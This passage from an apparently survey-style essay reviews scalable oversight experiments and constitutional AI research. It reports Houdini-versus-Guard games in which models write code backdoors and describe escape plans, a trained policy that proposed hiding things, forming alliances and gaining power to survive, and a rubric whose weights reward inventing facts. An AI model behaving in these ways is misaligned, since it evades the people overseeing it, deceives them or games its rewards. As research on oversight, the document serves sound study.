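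The figures in the table are already for the best version of a strategy called nested oversight, in which a trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted supervisor of the next, and so on. Smaller gaps make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. Suppose the Guard has a 300-point advantage when the two models are equally able, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. With a single step across a gap of 400, the Guard is 100 points behind and wins 36% of the time. With two steps of 200, it is 100 points ahead in each and wins 64% of the time, so the chance that both succeed is 0.64 × 0.64, or 41%. With three steps, the chance drops to 38%. Without the 300-point advantage, splitting the gap in two would lower the chance from 9% to 6%.

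The choice of task therefore matters a great deal. In debate, better judges did better and more capable debaters were no harder to judge, which is what a developer would want. In the code game, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard. More capable Houdinis were more likely to write backdoors that worked but, oddly, their backdoors were no subtler.

Engels and colleagues describe several ways in which the games are easier or stranger than real supervision. The backdoors were often obvious to people. In the wargames, the models described what they would do to escape, which is very different from doing it. The debaters always argued against each other, whereas capable models might cooperate to deceive the judge. The measure of general ability also partly reflects what visitors like. The percentages are best used to compare tasks, and they are a poor forecast of how often real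 oversight would fail.

### Experts who can only rule answers out

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) considers questions that span too many fields for any one expert. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient but still able to say that the problem is not the heart. The paper shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such partial judgements.

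Each question has K possible answers, and each answer has its own specialist. For every question, the researchers pick a specialist at random and ask whether the answer lies in that person's field. A "yes" gives the correct answer, while a "no" rules out one option. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the ruled-out option, its estimated accuracy is

(K − 1)q − (K − 2)

On questions with four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 90% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%. The ruled-out option is never the correct answer and accounts for a third of wrong answers, so a model that picks it on 10% of questions is estimated to be wrong on 30%.

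Partial judgements are less informative than full answers, so researchers need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many to reach the same precision, where A is the model's accuracy. In this example, they would need about 3.9 times as many. They also used the estimate to guide an automatic search for better AI agents, which improved the agents' performance, so the method can provide a training signal as well as a test.

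This proposal is rare in letting people supervise work that none of them could check alone. But it needs questions that divide neatly between specialists, and it is sensitive to their mistakes. With four options, each percentage point of error in q moves the estimate by three points. The method also relies on a list of possible answers, which a long piece of software or a research plan does not have.

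### Research proposals without an answer key

Many of the judgements that AI companies would like to automate have no answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows Program and Anthropic, tested one such judgement: which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. A good judge could save months of work on a bad idea, but it may take years to find out whether an idea was good.

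Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. Four experienced safety researchers scored each set from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, a preference from one pair of researchers matched the other pair's only 53% of the time, barely above chance. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others came from misreading the proposal. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion, counting only preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

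The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose the experts' favourite 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues report that leading models scored as low as about 41%, and that every model except Fable 5 was within two standard deviations of chance. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of around ten points either way. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

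Readers of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that the comparison was unfair because the researchers could talk to each other and the models could not, and before the discussion the researchers barely agreed either. One reader calculated that people had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used little reasoning and could not search the web. In reply, a member of the team accepted that a more precise conclusion would be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion, but added that each label involved only two people working for under an hour, and that a reasoning model should be able to use its thinking time at least as well as people use a scripted discussion.

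These labels are expensive and hard to get right, so they combine the two problems that gave scalable oversight its two meanings. The agreement rate is again a weak measure, because nobody carried out the 92 pairs of projects. A model that disagrees with the experts may have poor judgement or may have noticed something they missed. *TasteVal* (2026) scores research judgement against the results of experiments, and Claude Opus 5.5 did better on it than the human experts. The two benchmarks cover different kinds of research, so they do not contradict each other. But *TASTE* alone shows only that models' choices differ from those of experienced safety researchers, not that models are worse at choosing research.

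*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a university team, is a larger test of a similar skill. It contains 1,099 research proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, and uses the reviewers' soundness scores as labels. This saves the cost of recruiting experts, though a reviewer's score is still an opinion.

### Universities, companies and small organisations

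If companies studied oversight while universities only looked for cheap labels, the authors of these experiments would nearly all work for companies. They don't.

| Study | Where the authors worked |
|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Anthropic and Surge AI, with one independent researcher |
| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | OpenAI |
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | University College London, Anthropic and others |
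| Kenton and colleagues, 2024 | Google DeepMind |
| Engels and colleagues, 2025 | MIT |
| *Confirmation bias*, 2025 | Modulo Research and other small organisations, Princeton, Georgia Tech |
| Yin and colleagues, 2025 | University of Tokyo and RIKEN |
| *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026 | Palaestra Research, with one independent researcher |
| Brown-Cohen and colleagues, 2026 | Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute, Berkeley, the University of Texas at Austin |
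| Baig and colleagues, 2026 | Anthropic and its fellowship programme |
| Ho and colleagues, 2026 | University of Maryland |

Companies did much of the early work, and the university papers here mostly came later, but university researchers also made independent contributions. The MIT team measured how oversight changes with the capability gap, and the reanalysis in *Confirmation bias* undercut an encouraging result from Anthropic. The prover-estimator paper's three university authors found and fixed an error in the main theorem of an early version.

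Some of the outside work had company support. OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants offered academics money for research on supervising very capable models, and *TASTE* came out of an Anthropic programme. This support makes it hard to say how much academics would have done without it. Small organisations such as Modulo and Palaestra do not fit on either side of the supposed split.

The table is a selection, so it cannot show what proportion of university research concerns oversight. But it does show that researchers could study oversight on a small budget. *Confirmation bias* needed an existing model and 192 people recruited online, and the MIT experiments needed existing models and a set of games.

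### Whether artificial tests are worth running

Bodkin and colleagues write that scalable oversight has made progress "in limited scenarios" but that no one has documented a frontier AI company using these protocols in production. They mean protocols such as debate, not AI feedback in general, which is widely used. Companies publish little about how they train their models, so some may use such protocols without saying so. Still, four years after the first sandwiching experiment, the lack of a public example is a reasonable cause for doubt.

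Bowman and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection. They conceded that oversight techniques were often unnecessary and cumbersome with the models of 2022. But they argued that researchers should practise while experts can still catch the mistakes, because later the mistakes might be discovered only through their consequences. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses programming and puzzles for a similar reason, since a computer can check the answers and therefore the judge. The paper describes the use of debate on work that a computer cannot check, such as designing experiments, as a hypothesis.

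Artificial tasks can be a sound test of oversight as long as they preserve the feature that makes real oversight hard. The first sandwiching experiment partly failed to preserve it, because its participants knew things the model did not. Critics found this problem by examining the data, and the next study used harder questions, which is some evidence that artificial tests can improve. But none of these tests includes a policy that has trained for a long time against its judge.

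Companies have begun to rely on AI supervision that nobody has tested in this way. Bodkin and colleagues report that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, under a definition that requires a person to approve the output but not to understand it. They also quote an OpenAI researcher, who writes as roon, saying that staff now have "no choice" but to ask a second copy of the company's Astra model to read what the first produced.

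## Written principles: who chooses them and whether models follow them

Constitutional AI also promised that outsiders would be able to read and debate what a developer had trained a model to value. That promise doesn't depend on whether the judge is weaker or stronger than the policy. Bai and colleagues chose the word "constitutional" partly to emphasize that every developer chooses some set of principles, even if it stays hidden. They added that because their own list contained so little information, "it's worth studying these bits carefully".

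Researchers have since studied who should write the principles, whether trained models follow them, and whether the principles behind existing labels can be inferred.

### A constitution written by the public

Anthropic's employees wrote the company's first lists of principles. In 2023 Anthropic and an outside organisation, the Collective Intelligence Project, asked members of the public to write another. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population in age, gender, income and geography. They admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in a pilot without this filter had submitted confused and off-topic statements. The filter probably skewed the sample toward people who already followed the subject. The researchers assumed this bias would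 be small because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having discussed generative AI in the past month is a stricter requirement.

The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. Each had to vote on 30 statements before contributing one. They cast 38,252 votes and wrote 1,127 statements, which moderators cut to 275. The moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and requests that training on principles could not fulfil, such as having the AI report illegal activity.

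Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers then ranked the statements by a measure of agreement across both:

consensus = (share of group A that agrees) × (share of group B that agrees)

Before the researchers cleaned the data, group A had 708 people and group B had 386. If 86% of each group supports a statement, its score is 0.74. If everyone in A supports another statement but only 60% of B does, about 86% of all voters still agree with it, but its score is only 0.60. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the first statement would enter the constitution.

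*Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a 2026 work of legal scholarship, objects that this process is a kind of majority rule. The consensus score addresses part of that objection, since a small group can block a statement it dislikes. But it doesn't protect a minority whose members are spread across both groups. It also avoids some disagreements instead of settling them. For example, the list includes neither the statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights nor the one that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

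Huang and colleagues based the cutoff for public statements on Anthropic's constitution, which by then had 58 principles containing about 95 distinct ideas. They took the top statements until they also had 95 ideas, merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions to a judge. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".

The two lists shared about half of their ideas. The public's list put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and it more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid.

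Anthropic then trained two models that differed only in their constitution.

| Measure | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

A lead of 22 Elo points means raters would prefer the second model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues call this difference barely significant, while Anthropic's blog post on the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, reports no significant difference. The clearest gap was on a test of social stereotypes, where the public model showed less bias on all nine dimensions. The reduction was especially large for disability, which fits the list's emphasis on accessibility.

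The two lists had only half their ideas in common, yet they produced surprisingly similar models. One reason may be that Anthropic trained both models on the same prompts. It now considers this "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may have had no relevant prompts. A principle about disability, for example, can hardly affect a label when neither response concerns disability.

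The models did differ on questions that the researchers wrote to bring out differences between the two constitutions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence that it was real, and the other model refused to answer. But these examples are hand-picked, and Huang and colleagues say they had no direct measure of whether either model followed its constitution.

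### Longer lists and more general ones

Bai and colleagues had already varied the number of principles in their 2022 paper. In the critique-and-revision stage, they found that using more principles had no significant effect on the harmlessness scores a reward model gave the revised answers. They expected a longer list to make the answers more varied, which helps reinforcement learning, but did not measure this. In the labelling stage, drawing from 16 principles gave a more robust reward model than using the same one for every label.

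The flat result is less surprising given that many of the principles restated the same general idea and the score measured harm in general. A principle about content for children could change many answers without affecting that score. The experiment therefore suggests that a few principles are enough to make answers broadly harmless, but it can't show that any particular principle has no effect.

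Kundu and colleagues asked whether one very general idea could replace a list of specific ones. They wanted to discourage five traits in a model: a stated desire for power, for self-preservation or for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on having its own identity. They wrote four targeted principles for each trait, and another nine principles that all amounted to "do what's best for humanity". A model with 175 billion parameters labelled the same pairs of responses under each list, so the two reward models trained on those labels differed only in the principles used for labelling.

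The general principles did nearly as well on some traits. They did worst on the desire for an identity, where the reward model preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suspect that this trait is too loosely connected to the good of humanity. The general principles seemed to work only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters, and not at 52 billion or below.

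They then trained policies, one of them on the general principles together with human labels for helpfulness. Crowdworkers found it nearly as harmless as a policy trained on the 2022 principles, and it also handled questions that the 2022 principles did not address. When asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, the policy trained on the 2022 principles suggested hiding it, making alliances and building up power, while the policy trained on the general principles replied that it would not deceive or harm anyone just to survive.

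Kundu and colleagues conclude that specific principles still give finer control, and they see "a potentially huge problem" with general ones, which leave the AI to decide what is good for humanity. How it interprets that will depend on culture, language and era, and presumably on the text it was trained on. In one small example from the experiment, the policy declined to express an opinion when asked whether it would say that "we should welcome immigrants into our country", and it was similarly neutral on most questions about beliefs and politics. None of the nine principles mentions political neutrality, so someone who had read them all would have had little reason to predict this.

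Anthropic has since moved toward general guidance. Its *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts setting clear rules with cultivating good judgement. When Anthropic introduced the document, it said that models need to understand the reasons for what it asks of them, and that it keeps fixed rules, or "hard constraints", for a few high-stakes behaviours. It also conceded that rules can make a model's actions "more predictable, transparent, and testable". Relying on judgement may well produce better behaviour in unforeseen situations, but it gives up some of the transparency that was a reason for writing a constitution.

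In 2022 the principles shaped training only through critiques, revisions and labels. The document has since become training material itself. Anthropic reports that training on model-written documents about Claude's constitution, or on stories about AIs behaving admirably, was surprisingly effective at reducing misbehaviour by AI agents.

### How closely trained models follow their principles

*C3AI*, by researchers at the University of Cambridge and Nokia Bell Labs, tested individual principles before and after training. The researchers first collected 185 principles and had a small model, Llama-3-8B, apply each one to 1,800 conversations in which people had already chosen between two responses. On average, the model's choice matched the human one 57.8% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The best principle reached 62.5% and the worst 51.1%.

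Positively worded principles, such as "choose the response that is most reliable", matched people's choices more often than negatively worded ones. The odds of a match were 27% higher, which would raise a 55% agreement rate to about 61%.

These figures are a poor guide to which principles are worth having. The principle against giving financial advice scored only 51.3%, presumably because few of the conversations involved money. And a developer may want a principle precisely because people would otherwise choose badly.

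The researchers then trained two versions of a small Llama model on 11,230 conversations about harmful topics, one using all 58 of Anthropic's principles and the other using 15 of them. They chose the 15 by mapping which principles tend to favour the same responses and dropping the redundant ones. Llama-3-8B then compared each trained model's responses with those of the model before this training, under one principle at a time. The table shows the share of comparisons that the trained model won.

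| Principle | Trained on 58 principles | Trained on 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding aggression | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Caution about medical advice | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Friendliness | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Putting humanity first | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Ethical sensitivity | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| All 58 principles | 45.5% | 45.9% |

The model had become slightly worse overall when judged by the principles used to train it, but its safety scores went up. Its score on a test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) rose from 0.45 to 0.58 with 58 principles and to 0.68 with 15. A developer who ran only the safety tests would have concluded that the constitution was working.

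*C3AI* suggests that models handle clear prohibitions better than abstract ideals. Another possible explanation is the training data, all of which concerned harmful topics. A cautious reply to a harmful request can easily satisfy a rule against aggression while seeming unfriendly. Some of the low figures may also be due to Llama-3-8B, which is a weak judge of something as vague as ethical sensitivity.

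More recent tests use longer documents. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions whose answers follow from a written constitution. A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model given the constitution answered 98.3% of a sample correctly, which shows that the document does determine the answers. The paper's own 3-billion-parameter models scored around 67%. This gap is harder to interpret, because the Qwen model was much larger and also had the constitution to refer to.

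Rhodes and Singer (2026), in *BMMS*, tested commercial models against the documents that AI companies publish about how their models should behave, including OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's constitution. They broke each document into separate rules and kept those that a model could obey or break in a single response or action. For each rule they wrote a direct request, a realistic scenario, a borderline case and a prompt that pushes the model to break it. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged the responses, scoring compliance as 0, a marginal case as 0.5 and a violation as 1. A model's overall score is

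1 − (sum of weight × average violation) / (sum of weights)

where a strict rule has a weight of 5 and a softer one 1.5. If a model averages 0.25 on one strict rule and 0.5 on one soft rule, its score is 1 − (1.25 + 0.75)/6.5, or about 0.69.

GPT-4o failed 70.7% of the strict rules that applied to it in OpenAI's document, while two Claude models failed 0% and 9.1% of those in Anthropic's. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so this result is weak evidence about OpenAI's current models. In a more informative comparison across companies, Rhodes and Singer found no clear sign that models follow their own developer's rules better than a rival's, after allowing for how hard each document is to follow. Any well-behaved model would do much of what these documents require anyway, so a high score does not show that the document caused the behaviour.

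The scores also depended on which model judged the responses. When Rhodes and Singer had models from two other companies judge the same responses, the ranking stayed the same, but one model's score varied by as much as 0.22. That is two-thirds of the gap between the lowest and highest scores of the tested models, 0.55 and 0.88.

### Recovering principles from existing labels

Ordinary RLHF data has no written constitution. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) tried to infer one from a set of preference labels. They searched for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of the labels as possible. Agreement with the labels is the right measure because the aim is to describe the raters' choices, whether or not those choices were correct.

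The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair of responses, sees which one the rater chose, and proposes several principles that might explain the choice.
2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The researchers keep one principle at random from each group.
4. A language model applies every remaining principle to every pair, voting for the first response, the second, or neither if the principle isn't relevant.
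5. The researchers drop principles that are rarely relevant or do not help, and rank the rest by the number of correct votes minus the number of wrong ones.

Suppose there are 100 pairs. "Choose the more detailed answer" applies to 60 of them and is right on 40 and wrong on 20, for a net score of 20. "Choose the answer that admits uncertainty" applies to only 12 and is right on 11 and wrong on 1, for a net score of 10. The first principle ranks higher even though it is wrong on a third of the pairs it applies to. A principle that applies to only five pairs is dropped however accurate it is, because a principle must usually apply to at least 10% of pairs.

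Findeis and colleagues took human labels from AlpacaEval and reversed every one, so that the answer raters had rejected counted as the winner. GPT-4o with no principles agreed with only 27% of the reversed labels. With principles extracted from 65 pairs, it agreed with 66% of the labels on a separate set of pairs. Principles did not improve agreement with the original labels, since GPT-4o's own preferences were already close to the raters'.

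The method can also expose habits that raters might not admit to. One extracted principle favours the response that is "overly lengthy and lacks brevity". It correctly predicted about 57% of choices on Chatbot Arena and 58% in PRISM, a collection of conversations about values and controversial subjects with raters from diverse backgrounds. Another principle favours neutrality over information. Where it applied, it was right 58% of the time in PRISM but 41% of the time on Chatbot Arena, so a reward model trained on one dataset could learn the opposite preference from one trained on the other.

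Findeis and colleagues also compared two groups of PRISM raters born in different regions. One group's choices fitted a preference for concise answers, while the other's more often fitted a preference for detailed descriptions. With only 30 and 80 pairs, and none set aside for testing, the comparison suggests what the method could do but is weak evidence about the groups.

The researchers caution that raters may never have had a recovered principle in mind, even though it fits their labels, and that quite different lists of principles may fit equally well. A few sentences also leave out much of what went into the raters' choices. Even so, the method weakens one of the original arguments for constitutional AI, that human labels are unreadable, because a developer can publish an approximate summary of them. A constitution still has the advantage that the developer writes it before training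 and can change it.

### Principles as a way to save labels and raise scores

Other researchers used written principles for purposes that had little to do with public scrutiny. In *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023), Sun and colleagues presented principles as a way to train their model, Dromedary, with very few human annotations. This repeats the annotation framing, with a written list replacing the labels. UltraFeedback's creators gave principles to the models that wrote the answers, to make those answers more varied.

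Since late 2024, written criteria have been used most actively in rubrics, which are checklists each written for a single prompt. A judge marks each response against the checklist, and the result becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. Lambert explains that reinforcement learning had succeeded on tasks where a program can check the final answer, and developers wanted to extend it to tasks where no program can. Rubrics have improved models' scientific reasoning and factual accuracy, among other skills.

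In Lambert's example, a museum curator asks for five obscure artifacts, each from a different culture and period, for an exhibition about ancient mysteries. Five of the rubric's ten items are hard rules: the response must list exactly five artifacts, take each from a different culture and period, describe their significance, describe what is mysterious about them, and convey a sense of intrigue. The other five, labelled principles, cover clear and accurate communication, precision, engaging language, thoughtful selection and consistent style.

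The example marks importance with labels instead of numbers, so suppose a developer gives two points for each hard rule and one for each principle, for a maximum of 15. A response that describes only four artifacts, all real and very well described, breaks the first hard rule and scores 13. A response that describes five but invents one satisfies every hard rule. It scores 14 if the judge notices the invention and takes off the point for accuracy, and 15 if the judge misses it. Training on this rubric would teach the policy that inventing an artifact is better than describing only four.

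A different set of weights would fix this case, and Lambert quotes more careful instructions for science questions. They specify 7 to 20 items, with weights from 1 to 5 and negative weights for common mistakes, and they give the language model that writes the rubric an ideal answer to work from. Developers usually need a rubric for every training prompt, which would be expensive to write by hand.

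Rubrics are thus more explicit than a constitution about what makes a particular answer good, but much harder for an outsider to review. At ten items each, rubrics for 50,000 prompts would contain half a million criteria, which is again more text than anyone can summarise. A model also writes these criteria, whereas constitutional AI reserved the choice of principles for people.

### Who took up the question

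Academics studied the constitution mostly outside the research on training methods that produced UltraFeedback and Zephyr. Huang and colleagues presented the public constitution at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. *C3AI* appeared at a web conference under the heading of human-centred computing, and shortened its list of principles with a method that psychometrics researchers use to trim questionnaires. It also describes an interactive tool by Petridis and colleagues that helps people write principles for a chatbot. In legal scholarship, *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) treats the readable document as one of the main differences between Anthropic's method and other kinds of AI feedback, and discusses Anthropic's version under the heading "Private Constitutional AI".

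These researchers were interested in whose values a model learns and whether people can inspect those values, questions that don't arise when AI feedback is treated only as a cheaper source of labels. Their work seems to have had little influence on how developers train models. Lambert writes that constitutional AI has many extensions but few have been documented as clear improvements to training recipes. That is a demanding test for work that often aimed for legitimacy or transparency, because a fairer way of choosing principles may not raise any benchmark score.

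Practical difficulty probably also kept the two kinds of research apart. Anthropic's first models in the public constitution experiment answered "hey" by apologising for their inappropriate and harmful previous responses, because the harmlessness data carried too much weight. The team doubted that it could have trained the models without working closely with the method's original developers. Outside researchers had less help; the *C3AI* team used a simpler training method with no revision stage, and Findeis and colleagues used only prompts.

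Companies studied written principles alongside universities. Anthropic compared general principles with specific ones and developed the public constitution with its partner. Both companies and universities were slow to test whether a trained model follows each principle on its list. Kundu and colleagues tested this for a handful of traits in 2023, but *C3AI* still described the general question as unexplored in 2025.

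### Why a readable list is not a readable judge

In a memo on the public constitution, Anthropic told policymakers that developers can disclose in plain language the values used to steer a model. However, that language affects the model only through a judge that has to interpret it.

One of the public's principles calls for a response that gives "balanced and objective information" and covers "all sides" of a question. Suppose a judge applies it to two answers about whether the moon landing was faked, one setting out the evidence that it was real and the other giving equal space to people who say it was staged. The judge will pick the first if it gives more weight to "objective" and the second if it gives more weight to "all sides". The public model's reply suggests that training favoured the first reading, which nobody could have learned from the list of principles alone.

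Different judges apply the same principles differently. Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the principles that GPT-4o had extracted from the reversed labels. GPT-4o reached 66% agreement using them, while GPT-3.5 did no better than chance, apparently because it could not override its usual preferences. Replacing the judge can therefore change what a model learns even when the constitution stays the same.

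Principles also conflict, and the lists don't rank them. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left such trade-offs to the model. In the 2022 method, the judge sees one randomly drawn principle at a time, so it never has to weigh two against each other. The reward model combines the resulting labels into a single score, and the balance between principles in that score depends partly on which prompts the developer happened to collect and how much weight each kind of data received. The apologetic replies to "hey" came from that weighting, so the text of the constitution does not explain them.

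Written reasoning from the judge could help, as Bai and colleagues hoped, although the critiques in their own study were often inaccurate. Developers could address the problem more directly by publishing a sample of the judge's decisions on difficult pairs along with the principles. Readers could then check how the judge applied "harmful" or "balanced" in cases they could assess for themselves.
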